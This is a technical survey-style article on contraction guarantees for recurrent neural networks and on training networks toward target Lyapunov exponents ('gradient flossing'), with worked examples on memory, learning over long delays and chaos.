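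A metric expresses such a weighting as a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues. The squared length of a perturbation δ becomes δᵀMδ instead of δᵀδ. In the example, M is diag(1, 10,000), but M can also vary with the state. In a continuous-time model dx/dt = f(x), a tiny perturbation follows dδ/dt = Aδ, where A is the Jacobian of f at the current state. By the product rule, its squared length changes at the rate

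δᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)δ

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The model contracts at rate λ in a region if every state there satisfies

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ⪯ 0

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that multiplying the matrix by δᵀ on the left and δ on the right never gives a positive number. The squared length then falls at a rate of at least 2λ times its current value, so the length falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). We can join two distant states by a curve and treat it as a chain of tiny perturbations. Each perturbation shrinks, so the two trajectories converge as long as the whole curve stays in the region.

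*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) also requires the eigenvalues of M to lie between two positive numbers a and b. This turns the result into a bound on ordinary distance:

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a) e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

The factor √(b/a) is the overshoot, which is 100 in the example, and choosing λ does not determine it. With a shrinkage factor of 0.9 per step, the bound then stays above the initial distance for 43 steps. This matters for models that restart often. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that some controllers restart their recurrent model so frequently that errors in the starting state never have time to fade.

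### Models that converge for every weight setting

Each training step changes the weights and could break the inequality. One solution is to compute the weights from a formula whose output always satisfies it, as some networks do to keep their matrices orthogonal. For example, computing a single recurrent weight as 0.9 tanh θ keeps it between −0.9 and 0.9 for any real number θ.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) extends this idea to a whole network. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) combines a linear update of the state with a layer whose outputs feed back into itself, so the network solves an equation for those outputs at every time step. The feedback lets one layer represent a deep feed-forward network.

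A REN contracts if a certain matrix H, which combines its weights with a metric, has only positive eigenvalues. Revay and colleagues compute H = XᵀX + εI from an unrestricted matrix X and a small positive ε, then recover the weights from the blocks of H, so every X gives a contracting network.

A small change to one block sets a chosen convergence factor α. In this formula, α multiplies the squared length, so a designer who wants distances to shrink by a factor of 0.9 has to enter 0.81. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) writes the condition with α² instead, so the designer can enter 0.9 directly.

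Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibrations measured on an F-16 fighter jet while a device shook one wing. The contracting REN had a test error of 16% of the signal's size, compared with 24% for an earlier contracting network, and was slightly more accurate than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network without a convergence guarantee. The contracting REN was still sensitive to its inputs, and a search found input changes that it amplified 91-fold. Limiting the amplification to 10-fold raised the test error to 30%.

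RENs are slow because they solve an equation at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the feedback layer with a deep 1-Lipschitz network and requires the linear part to shrink any signal that passes from the deep network's output back to its input, so a perturbation shrinks each time it goes round the loop. On five tasks, R2DNs ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than RENs with similar numbers of weights. They were slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel, but better at estimating the state of a simulated reaction. The R2DN formula guarantees a convergence factor below 1 but does not fix its value.

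Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, give a formula with an explicit rate for the continuous-time network dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu), where u is the input and Ψ an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. The weight matrix is

W = 2√(1−c) diag(e^d) S VᵀV − diag(e^(2d)) (VᵀV)²

where c is the chosen rate, d is any vector, V is any invertible matrix and S has a spectral norm of at most 1. The formula produces exactly the matrices that satisfy their contraction condition. For a single unit, it reduces to W ≤ 1 − c. We can check this directly, because a perturbation of one unit changes at the rate −1 + W × slope, which is at most −c for every slope between 0 and 1 if W ≤ 1 − c. A weight of −100 is therefore allowed, whereas a cap on the size of W would exclude it.

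The network classifies images by settling into its resting state, which contraction makes unique. On CIFAR-10, it reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 weights, compared with 74.0% for an earlier network of this type with 172,000. The weights depend on the image, so the guarantee covers perturbations of the internal state and does not limit the response to a changed image.

### Recovering from an unfamiliar start

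A robot that imitates a person's movements may start from a position that no demonstration covered. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) uses a continuous-time REN to plan the robot's path. An invertible network maps the REN's state to the robot's position and preserves the contraction rate γ, which the designer can set or have learned during training.

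The training data were handwriting motions in the plane and demonstrations for a simulated robot arm, described by 14 joint positions and velocities. Each test started near a demonstrated starting point, at a distance of at most 10% of that point's distance from the origin. The table gives the mean squared distance from the demonstrated paths. The two stable methods guarantee only that the robot reaches the target.

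| Method | Handwriting, demonstrated starts | Handwriting, new starts | Robot arm, demonstrated starts | Robot arm, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, no guarantee | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| Stable method SNDS | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| Stable method SDS-EF | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| Contracting method | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

From starting points in the demonstrations, the contracting method was about as accurate as the best alternative, so the guarantee did not visibly reduce accuracy here. From new starting points, its error was 2.6 to 5.6 times smaller than that of the best alternative. Contraction may not explain the whole gap, because the other methods also differed in learning from velocities, where small errors accumulate along the path.

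Abyaneh and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error from a new starting point. Apart from the overshoot, the initial displacement contributes an amount proportional to about (1 − e^(−2γ))/(2γ), which is 0.43 for γ = 1 and 0.10 for γ = 5. They warn that higher rates make the model less expressive.

### Penalties at sampled states

A designer can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for violating the contraction inequality. In *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs*, Pouladi (2026) proposes training the network and its metric together. The penalty grows with the largest eigenvalue of the inequality's left-hand side at sampled states, some slightly displaced from the data. Pouladi has not yet run the experiments, and stresses that finding no violations at a finite number of samples does not prove that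 the inequality holds at the states in between.

For example, take dx/dt = −x − sin(2πx) and sample the states −1, 0 and 1. At all three, the derivative of the right-hand side is −1 − 2π ≈ −7.3, so the inequality holds with λ = 7 and M = 1, and the penalty is practically zero. But a trajectory that starts at 0.5 goes to 0, while one that starts at 0.7 goes to about 0.84. The system has three stable states, so it does not contract.

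Verification after training can close this gap. If the largest eigenvalue of the left-hand side is −0.3 at one state and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the condition holds everywhere within 0.15 of that state. Repeating this check on a fine enough grid of states covers a whole region. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) instead computes the range of values that a trained controller, its metric and their derivatives can take over a box of states. Both methods certify only the region they check.

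An earlier approach penalised slow convergence to the right answer. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, trained classifiers that process an input in continuous time from 0 to 1. Let V be the classification loss if the process stopped now. Their penalty is

max(0, dV/dt + κV)

at sampled states and times, where κ is the chosen rate. If it is zero everywhere, V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt), so κ = 5 reduces the loss to 0.7% of its initial value by the end.

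On CIFAR-10, this lowered the test error from 18.5% to 17.2%, and from 75.7% to 59.0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. A variant for networks with larger states, which checks the condition only along computed trajectories, did not help against that attack. The convergence guarantee applies only to training examples and only if the penalty reaches exactly zero. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues note that larger values of κ can make training harder.

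### The cost in memory

The chosen rate of convergence also limits how long a network can retain information. In a contracting network, the effect of the starting state fades over time. The effect of early inputs fades too, because changing an input perturbs the next state. When a network reads an MNIST digit one pixel at a time, 783 steps follow the first pixel. With a contraction factor of 0.9 per step and no overshoot, the effect of that pixel shrinks to about 10⁻³⁶ of its initial size, while a factor of 0.999 could preserve 46% of it.

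If the input stays constant, every trajectory of a contracting network ends in the same resting state, so the network cannot store a yes or no by settling into one of two stable states. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) argues instead for giving recurrent networks several stable states, which researchers believe let them retain information for long periods.

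The limitation also affects problems with several correct answers. *Multi-Attractor GNNs* (2026) proves that a contracting recurrent network that takes a graph as input cannot reach two different solutions for the same graph. For one family of random graphs, it also cannot produce a valid solution every time. Nor can a contracting network reproduce the long-term behaviour of a chaotic system, because its largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, which rules out chaos.

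One way to preserve memory is to require contraction only in parts of the state space. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) uses this definition for models of nerve cells, where two trajectories approach each other as long as both stay in the same contraction region. The system dx/dt = x − x³ is a simple example. The derivative of its right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is below −0.5 when x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. Each of these two regions contains one stable state, at 1 or −1, and no trajectory leaves either region. The system can therefore store one bit indefinitely and still correct small perturbations at a guaranteed rate, but a perturbation that pushes x past 0 destroys the memory.

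Another option is to weaken the condition. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) studies 2-contraction, which requires small areas to shrink but allows lengths to grow. For example, if perturbations grow at rate 0.1 in one direction and shrink at rate 0.3 in another, areas still shrink at rate 0.2. Under this condition, every trajectory of a three-unit Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, settles into one of several resting states, so the network can store memories and cannot be chaotic. But 2-contraction does not guarantee that two nearby trajectories end up in the same state.

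A designer can also make only some components of the state contract. For example, one component could hold a stored value while the rest converge to a behaviour that depends on it. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) describes contraction of the whole human brain as extremely unlikely, but suggests that individual modules may usefully contract. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) shows how to train the connections between contracting modules so that the combined network also contracts and therefore forgets its initial state.

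### A minimum rate of convergence

Under all these guarantees, perturbations may shrink faster than the chosen rate, but not more slowly. In the single-unit network with W = 0.5, the formula of Gokhale and colleagues guarantees a rate of 0.5, but the actual rate is 1 − 0.5 × slope. With tanh, the actual rate is close to 0.5 when the unit's input is near zero and close to 1 when the input is large, so it changes with the data.

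Revay and colleagues mention that a designer can set α above 1 to obtain "slowly expanding" networks. This allows perturbations to grow by up to the stated factor, but does not make them grow. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) adds a minimum sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. Changes in the inputs must therefore affect the outputs, but perturbations of the state may still die out faster than the required minimum rate.

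A lower limit on the state's sensitivity would need the reverse inequality,

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2μM ⪰ 0

which prevents any perturbation from shrinking faster than μ. Setting μ equal to λ would fix the rate exactly, but in every direction and at every state, as in the networks with scaled orthogonal layers. A network whose largest exponent has a chosen value while its other exponents remain free does not satisfy this pair of inequalities.

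## Using the divergence rate as a training target

A designer can also measure the divergence rate during training and steer it. The program estimates the network's largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, and adds its squared distance from a target rate r to the loss:

task loss + α (λ₁ − r)²

where α is a weight that the designer chooses. The added term is the same whether the rate is 0.1 below the target or 0.1 above it, so training can raise the rate as well as lower it, whereas the penalty that Kuehn and Wöhrer used can only lower it. The difficulty is computational, because λ₁ depends on a product of hundreds of Jacobians and gradient descent needs its derivative with respect to every weight.

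Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, showed how to compute this derivative for recurrent networks. The purpose was to make these networks easier to train on long sequences, which calls for a rate near zero. The usual flossing loss is therefore

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²

where k is the number of exponents that the designer wants to control. Using (λ₁ − r)² instead allows other targets.

### The divergence rate and the training gradient

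The divergence rate matters for training because the same matrices carry perturbations forward and error signals backward. Let T be the product of the one-step Jacobians from time s to a later time t. A tiny perturbation δ of the state at time s becomes Tδ at time t. Backpropagation turns the gradient g of the loss with respect to the state at time t into the gradient Tᵀg with respect to the state at time s. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the two processes have the same growth factors.

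Over n steps the largest growth factor is roughly e^(λ₁n). If λ₁ is −0.5, an error signal that travels back 40 steps shrinks to about 2 billionths of its original size. If λ₁ is 0.1, it can grow 55-fold over 40 steps and 1,100-fold over 70. Researchers have known about these problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients, since the early 1990s, and have developed remedies such as gated networks and orthogonal initial weights.

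The gradient with respect to the weights is a sum of contributions from all earlier time steps. When the divergence rate is negative, the most recent steps dominate this sum, so the gradient can have a normal size and still contain almost no information about an event 40 steps earlier.

A largest exponent of zero preserves the error signal in only one direction. After n steps, the ratio between the strongest of m directions and the weakest is approximately

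e^((λ₁ − λₘ)n)

If λ₁ is 0 and λₘ is −0.5, this ratio is about 500 million after 40 steps. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding the two signals can erase the weaker one. If the exponents differ by only 0.01, the ratio is about 1.5 after the same number of steps. Engelken checked the formula against simulations of an 80-unit network, using 256-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors, and it matched them well. Moving the 15 largest exponents towards zero reduced the ratio by a factor that grew exponentially with the number of steps.

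### Computing the exponents

Multiplying all the Jacobians together would not work in practice. The columns of the product would soon point in nearly the same direction, and its entries could become too large or too small for the computer to store. The standard algorithm instead follows k perturbation vectors and straightens them out as it goes:

1. Run the network for one step and compute the Jacobian J at the current state.
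2. Multiply J by a matrix Q, whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each column represents a tiny perturbation.
3. Split the result into a product Q′R. The columns of Q′ are again perpendicular and of length 1, and R has zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it. This is called a QR decomposition.
4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total, and use Q′ as the new Q.
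5. After n steps, divide the totals by n.

The i-th exponent is therefore

λᵢ = (1/n) × (sum over the steps of ln Rᵢᵢ)

The first diagonal entry, R₁₁, is the factor by which the first vector grew. R₂₂ is the length of the second vector after removing the part that lies along the first. Their product is the factor by which the area of the parallelogram the two vectors span grew.

In the two-axis map, which multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and the other by 0.5, the estimates take a few steps to settle. If the perturbations start as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), then in the first four steps R₁₁ is 0.82, 1.08, 1.17 and 1.20, and R₂₂ is 0.73, 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50. The logarithms approach ln 1.2 and ln 0.5, the map's two exponents. The early values are wrong because the vectors have not yet turned towards their final directions. Engelken therefore discards the start of the run when measuring exponents.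 The network's own state also settles during this period. The decomposition is not needed at every step, as long as the vectors never become nearly parallel.

### Differentiating through the algorithm

Each of these operations has a derivative, so backpropagation can run through the whole calculation. Write A for the product JQ, and let a bar over a matrix mean the derivative of the loss with respect to that matrix. The step back through the decomposition is

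Ā = (Q̄′ + Q′S) (R⁻¹)ᵀ

where S is the symmetric matrix that results from copying the lower triangle of RR̄ᵀ − Q̄′ᵀQ′ onto its upper triangle. With a single vector a and the loss ln‖a‖, the formula gives a/‖a‖², which is the ordinary derivative of ln‖a‖. From A, the gradient passes to the previous Q and to J, and through J to the weights and the network's states.

The flossing loss also needs backpropagation through many time steps, so its gradient might vanish or explode too. Engelken raises this objection and answers that the repeated decompositions avoid the badly behaved product T. However, J also depends on the current state, which depends on the weights through every earlier state. If λ₁ is −0.5, the influence of all earlier steps adds up to roughly 2.5 times that of a single step. If λ₁ is 0.1, the influence of the first step in a run of 300 grows by a factor of about 10¹³. The gradient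 of the flossing loss should be much more reliable for negative rates than for positive ones.

For a network with N units and k exponents, the QR decomposition takes operations proportional to N × k² per time step, in both the forward and backward passes. Engelken calls it the computational bottleneck, although multiplying J by the k vectors takes about N² × k operations, which is at least as many because k cannot exceed N. With 80 units and 75 exponents, these formulas give 450,000 operations for the decomposition and 480,000 for the multiplication. The decomposition can still be slower because processors are particularly fast at matrix multiplication.

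Flossing takes little time if the designer uses it only occasionally. In one experiment with 80 units, 500 epochs of flossing before training took about 37 seconds, and the 10,000 training epochs that followed took about 1,680 seconds. (An epoch in these experiments is one weight update.)

### A network with one neuron

The simplest recurrent network has one neuron with state h and one weight w:

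h′ = tanh(wh)

The Jacobian is a single number, the slope w(1 − h′²). If w is between 0 and 1, the state decays to 0. The slope there is w, so the divergence rate is ln w. A target of −0.5 requires w = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607.

Suppose that training starts from w = 0.9. The rate is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, and the loss (λ + 0.5)² is 0.156. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is

2(λ + 0.5)/w = 2 × 0.395/0.9 ≈ 0.877

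With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.9 − 0.088 = 0.812. The rate is now −0.208 and the loss is 0.085. After ten such steps, w is 0.607 and the rate has reached its target.

When w is greater than 1, the state moves away from 0 and settles at one of two other resting states. The tanh function is flatter there, so the slope falls below 1 again.

| Weight w | Resting state | Slope at the resting state | Divergence rate |
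|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0 | 0.607 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 or −0.50 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 or −0.96 | 0.17 | −1.79 |

The rate rises to zero at w = 1 and then falls, so this neuron cannot reach a positive target. Negative weights make the state change sign at every step, but they give the same rate as positive weights of equal size.

With a target of +0.5, the loss can never fall below 0.25. Starting from w = 0.9 with the same learning rate, the first step raises w to about 1.03. Above 1, a larger weight reduces the divergence rate, so the next step lowers w to 0.81. Training keeps pushing w up when it is below 1 and down when it is above.

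The target rate also does not determine what the network does. Weights of 0.607 and about 1.26 both give a rate of −0.5, but the neuron with w = 0.607 loses information about its starting state, while the one with w = 1.26 retains whether it started above or below zero. Gradient descent starting from w = 1.1 would reach w ≈ 1.26.

A short run can give a misleading rate. With w = 2 and a starting state of 0.01, the perturbation nearly doubles in each of the first three steps, so the estimated rate is 0.69, but a long run gives −1.79. A training program that used only three steps could therefore seem to reach a positive target even though all the neuron's trajectories settle down.

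### Which targets the networks reached

Engelken tested different targets on ten randomly initialised networks of 32 tanh units each. The networks received a stream of random numbers and had no task to learn, so the only loss was the squared difference between the largest exponent and the target. The exponent reached targets of −1, −0.5 and 0 in fewer than 100 epochs. But runs with positive targets "seem not to arrive" at a positive exponent, and Engelken gives no details or explanation.

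A network of 32 units can be chaotic, unlike a single neuron, so the failure must have another cause. All ten networks started with fairly weak recurrent weights, and random networks with such weights are usually not chaotic. Engelken notes that changing inputs also tend to suppress chaos. The unreliable gradient at positive rates may have contributed as well. Other researchers have trained small networks to positive rates, so the failure is not a general limit of such objectives.

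The method could also control several exponents together. Engelken moved the largest exponent, the largest 16 or all 32 close to zero. The exponents not included in the loss varied from network to network. A target for λ₁ alone therefore does not determine how many other directions preserve a signal.

The architecture affected which targets the networks reached. LSTM networks, whose gates protect stored values, reached a target of 0 in fewer than 100 epochs, but only some reached −1 in that time. Engelken suspects that the gates naturally keep the largest exponent near zero. Some ReLU networks started with a positive exponent, which flossing quickly reduced.

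Training in this way sets the average rate over a run with a particular kind of input. A network with a rate of −0.5 may still amplify perturbations at some states, and its rate may change with different inputs. Flossing can match a chosen rate more closely than a contracting network does, but it provides no guarantee.

### Learning over long delays

To test whether flossing helps learning, Engelken used artificial tasks in which the delay between a cue and the correct response can be set exactly. In the delayed copy task, the network receives one random number per time step and has to output the number it received d steps earlier, so it has to store d numbers at a time. In the delayed XOR task, the network has to report whether the inputs from d/2 and d steps earlier differ, which a linear network cannot compute.

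Networks of 80 tanh units failed to learn the copy task reliably for delays above 20. With 500 epochs of flossing before training, they learned it for a delay of 40. The networks without flossing already had initial weights at the value that theory recommends for large networks, so flossing improved on a good starting point.

On the XOR task with inputs of 0 and 1, networks trained without flossing did no better than chance at delays of 40 or more. Flossing before training let networks handle longer delays, but their accuracy still fell to chance at a delay of 70. Networks flossed again 500 epochs into training reached more than 80% at that delay. The advantage was similar for networks that started with orthogonal weights. The networks trained without flossing could represent a solution at these delays, but training did not find it. Engelken describes how to build such a solution by hand,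 using a chain of units that passes each input along and two ReLU units that compute the difference.

Simpler controls did not give the same improvement. Engelken tried limiting either the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights or the growth factor of each individual step. Neither accounts for the misalignment between successive steps.

Longer delays required more exponents near zero, partly because the network has to store more numbers when the delay is longer. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the delay itself from the effect of the amount stored. Flossing all 80 exponents before training was not enough for the longest delays, but repeating the flossing during training was.

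The size of the gradient may explain why repeated flossing helps. For the XOR task with a delay of 70, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's starting state stayed below one millionth in networks trained without flossing. Each round of flossing briefly raised it above 0.01. It then settled around 0.0001 and grew back to about 0.01 before accuracy rose above 50%. This order held in many separate networks, so the gradient's size could be an early sign that a network is about to learn.

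Flossing also let training change the weights in more directions. The strongest component of the weight gradient was about the same size with and without flossing, but the 20th and 40th strongest rose sharply after each round of flossing. Without flossing, they soon became extremely small.

The networks that learned successfully did not end up with a rate of exactly zero. On a version of the XOR task with three simultaneous inputs, their largest exponent after training was close to

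−0.2 × e^(−0.03d)

This gives a rate of −0.11 per step for a delay of 20, −0.06 for 40 and −0.024 for 70. A perturbation would shrink to about 11%, 9% and 18% of its size over the three delays. The rate was just high enough for a usable part of the signal to last through the delay. Networks that failed to learn had much lower exponents.

These experiments do not show that a network can keep a chosen divergence rate while learning a task. The networks reached the targets of −1 and −0.5 without being trained on a task. In the task experiments, the target was always zero, and ordinary training then moved the exponents to values that depended on the delay.

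### When flossing harms performance

Too much flossing made the networks worse. Engelken repeated a 500-epoch round of flossing after every 100 epochs of training on the XOR task with a delay of 70. After each round, accuracy dropped to almost 50%. It recovered quickly between rounds but never reached 100%. Networks that received only five rounds, all within the first 400 training epochs, did not have this problem.

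Engelken hypothesizes that memory and computation conflict. Preserving a signal over many steps requires some exponents to be close to zero, while computing XOR requires some units to work where tanh is curved and its slope is below 1. The conflict is clearest in the single neuron, whose rate is zero only at w = 1. Its state then decays towards 0, where tanh is nearly linear. In a larger network, stronger weights elsewhere can compensate for flat units, so the conflict is probably less strict. Engelken proposes testing the hypothesis on other architectures.

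Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, found a similar conflict in feed-forward networks, which they controlled without computing the exponent. Their rule compares how much each unit's output varies across a batch of images with how much the images themselves vary on average. If the output varies more, the rule slightly weakens some of the unit's incoming weights. If it varies less, the rule strengthens them. On its own, the rule brought the largest finite-time exponent close to zero in networks with nine hidden layers, whether they started with very weak or very strong weights.

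They then alternated the rule with gradient descent on MNIST. Gradient descent alone made the exponent increasingly positive and gave the best accuracy. With larger steps of the local rule, the exponent stayed closer to zero and accuracy fell. The two procedures changed the weights in partly opposite directions. Flossing and the local rule both adjust the weights without regard to the task, so each can undo part of what the network has learned.

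Putting the rate and the task into one loss should reduce this problem, because each update then balances the two. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), did this for classifiers by adding α(λ₁ − r)² to the cross-entropy loss. The weight α has to be tuned by hand.

### Limits of the method

Using a long-run average to control a finite calculation has several limits. The link between exponents and gradients is exact only for infinitely long runs. The training gradient sums products of Jacobians over many lengths, and an exponent describes only the longest. Engelken also points out that exponents describe a network's behaviour after it has settled, while many recurrent networks compute before they settle.

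An exponent measures how fast a perturbation grows, but not its direction. A network may perfectly preserve a direction unrelated to the cue it should remember. Flossing ignores these directions, and Engelken suggests that using them could improve the method. In short runs, the result may also depend on the algorithm's starting perpendicular vectors.

The run used for flossing must be long enough to cover the delay in the task. This length is known in advance for the artificial tasks, but a designer would have to guess it for text or sensor data. Engelken avoided standard benchmarks because their delays are not adjustable, so the evidence comes from small networks on artificial problems. Engelken has also proposed comparing flossing with using the extra computation for a larger network, but has not carried out the comparison.

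### Later versions

*Understanding and Optimizing Temporal Credit Assignment in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Engelken and Abbott, 2024) later applied flossing to a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses as nerve cells do, and moved its largest exponent towards zero. The paper also reported better learning on a memory task and on a task in which the network has to respond or hold back depending on an earlier context cue. These results add little independent evidence, because they came from networks without pulses and the memory task is the delayed copy task under another name.

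Pulses make training difficult because a unit either fires or does not, so a small change in its input usually has no effect on its output. The usual solution is to replace the pulse with a smooth function during backpropagation only. *Controlling Gradient Dynamics for Improved Temporal Learning in Neural Circuits* (Engelken, 2025) uses the same smooth function to compute "surrogate Lyapunov exponents" and moves them towards zero. *Analyzing and Improving Surrogate Gradient Training in Discrete Neural Networks* applies the idea to networks with discrete outputs. Both papers report faster and more successful training on tasks with long delays.

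A surrogate exponent describes how error signals travel backwards, but not how the network responds to a perturbation. If every unit outputs only 0 or 1 at each time step, a tiny perturbation usually disappears completely, whatever the surrogate exponent is. Training towards a target surrogate exponent may therefore help with learning without setting the network's actual divergence rate.

Engelken and Abbott, in *Understanding and Optimizing Gradients of Neural Networks Using Dynamical Systems Theory*, suggest treating the full Jacobian of a deep feed-forward network similarly. Exponents can also be used outside the loss. Zheng and Shlizerman (2025), in *Hyperpruning*, compare the exponents of pruned recurrent networks with those of the full network, and use the distance between them to decide which pruned networks to train further.

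Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Learning at the Onset of Chaos*, had a different reason for aiming at zero. They wanted a network that adapts quickly when its data change. Their loss is

prediction error + α|λ₁|

Penalizing |λ₁| instead of λ₁² keeps training pushing the rate toward zero with equal strength, even close to the target. The derivative of λ₁² has a size of 0.2 at λ₁ = −0.1 and shrinks further as the rate approaches zero, while the derivative of |λ₁| has a size of 1 at every nonzero rate.

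The network had four layers of 50 units and learned to predict the next point of the Lorenz system, three equations that can produce chaos. Halfway through the data, the parameters changed abruptly, and the motion went from slowly settling to chaotic. Training continued throughout. After the change, the prediction error was on average 1.96 times as large without the extra term as with it, over ten runs. The same ratio was 1.21 for a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, 0.73 for a penalty on their squares and 0.44 for dropout, each at its best setting, so the last two methods made the predictions worse.

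Benati and colleagues attribute the gain to the network exploring new behaviour more readily near the edge of chaos. But the new data were chaotic, and networks trained without the extra term always had negative divergence rates, so raising the rate towards zero may have helped simply by bringing the network closer to the system it had to imitate. An experiment in which the data change from chaotic to settling could help distinguish these explanations.

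The QR decomposition took little computation with three variables, but Benati and colleagues warn that the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of input variables. They also note that they tested the method only on small systems without noise.

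## Positive divergence rates and the difference between maximising and fixing them

Most attempts to steer the divergence rate aim at zero, and Engelken's runs with positive targets did not reach those targets. Some designers still want nearby trajectories to separate. They can either maximise the rate or train it towards a particular positive value, and these are different training problems.

### Uses of divergence

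Strongly chaotic systems produce signals that look random. Silk, Kirk and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Attractive Models via Automated Identification of Chaotic and Oscillatory Dynamical Regimes*, name encryption and random number generation as applications.

Divergence can also help an agent explore. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and the program usually adds random numbers to its actions so that it tries new things. Shibata (2025), in *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, instead relies on chaos in the agent's recurrent network to vary its behaviour.

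A third use is reservoir computing, which leaves a recurrent network untrained and trains only a linear layer that reads its states. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits*, built reservoirs of 300 tanh neurons and varied how they were connected. Randomly connected networks were chaotic and forecast a chaotic benchmark signal better than ordered networks did. But ordered networks classified handwritten digits better, and strongly chaotic ones were poor at passing an input signal to a distant part of the network because they lost it too quickly. Near the border between order and chaos, swapping the endpoints of 6% of the connections made a network chaotic, and undoing the swaps made it ordered again.

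Kim and colleagues avoided training the recurrent weights of a chaotic network, which is the hard part. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out that such networks are especially prone to exploding gradients.

### Divergence and information

Observing a chaotic system over time reveals information about its starting state. One example is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first. An observer who records only whether the number is below or above one half therefore learns one more binary digit of the starting value at every step. A small perturbation doubles at each step, so the divergence rate is ln 2, or one bit per step.

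Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, gives the general definition. Divide the state space into cells and record which cell the trajectory visits at each step. The entropy rate is the speed at which the entropy of this record grows, for the most revealing choice of cells. Ruelle's inequality limits it:

entropy rate ≤ sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents

Pesin's formula turns this inequality into an equality, but only if the long-run distribution of states is, roughly, smooth along the directions that stretch. The doubling map shows why this condition matters. If it starts at exactly 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Perturbations still double at each step, so the exponent is ln 2, but the record repeats, so the entropy rate is zero.

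The formula uses the sum of all the positive exponents, not just the largest. Clark calculated the full set of exponents for large networks with random weights and found that the number of positive ones grows in proportion to the number of neurons. At the same weight strength, a network with ten times as many neurons therefore has about ten times the entropy rate, although its largest exponent is nearly the same. Training the largest exponent to a target value fixes the entropy rate only if no other exponent is positive.

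A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 significant binary digits, so on a computer the doubling map, started between 0.5 and 1, reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there. The values of other chaotic maps keep changing, but their later output depends on rounding and eventually repeats. So a positive divergence rate alone does not make a map a good random number generator.

### Why a maximiser needs a second condition

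The map x′ = wx has the divergence rate ln w. Maximising this rate raises w forever unless something else stops it, whereas the loss (ln w − 0.5)² is smallest at w = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so training can stop there. Neither objective produces chaos in this map, because chaos also requires folding, and here the states grow without bound.

Yu and Chen (2012), in *Chaotifying Continuous-Time Nonlinear Autonomous Systems*, use feedback to produce the folding. They start with a system that settles to rest and add a feedback signal that cannot exceed a fixed size. They prove that, under a few conditions, the states stay bounded. The designer then adjusts the parameters by trial and error to obtain the desired exponents, because their theorem on chaos assumes these exponents and guarantees only boundedness.

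Bounding the states does not limit the divergence rate. The map that sends x to the fractional part of wx stays between 0 and 1, yet its rate is ln w for every w above 1, or about 6.9 for w = 1,000. The designer also has to limit how much each step can stretch the distance between nearby states. A Lipschitz constraint with constant L does this, which caps the rate at ln L.

Robot designers have used a different second condition, predictability. Homeokinesis, a principle for robot controllers, rewards both predictability and sensitivity, which is how much the robot's sensor readings change when its actions change. According to *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026), a robot that maximises only sensitivity behaves chaotically, and one that maximises only predictability stays still.

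Shibata's learning rule combines a minimum sensitivity with feedback from the agent's results. The sensitivity of a neuron is the slope of its activation function times the length of its weight vector. If a neuron's average sensitivity falls below 1.3, the rule raises it. Otherwise, the rule lowers the sensitivity when events turn out better than expected, which makes the agent's behaviour more repeatable, and raises it when they turn out worse.

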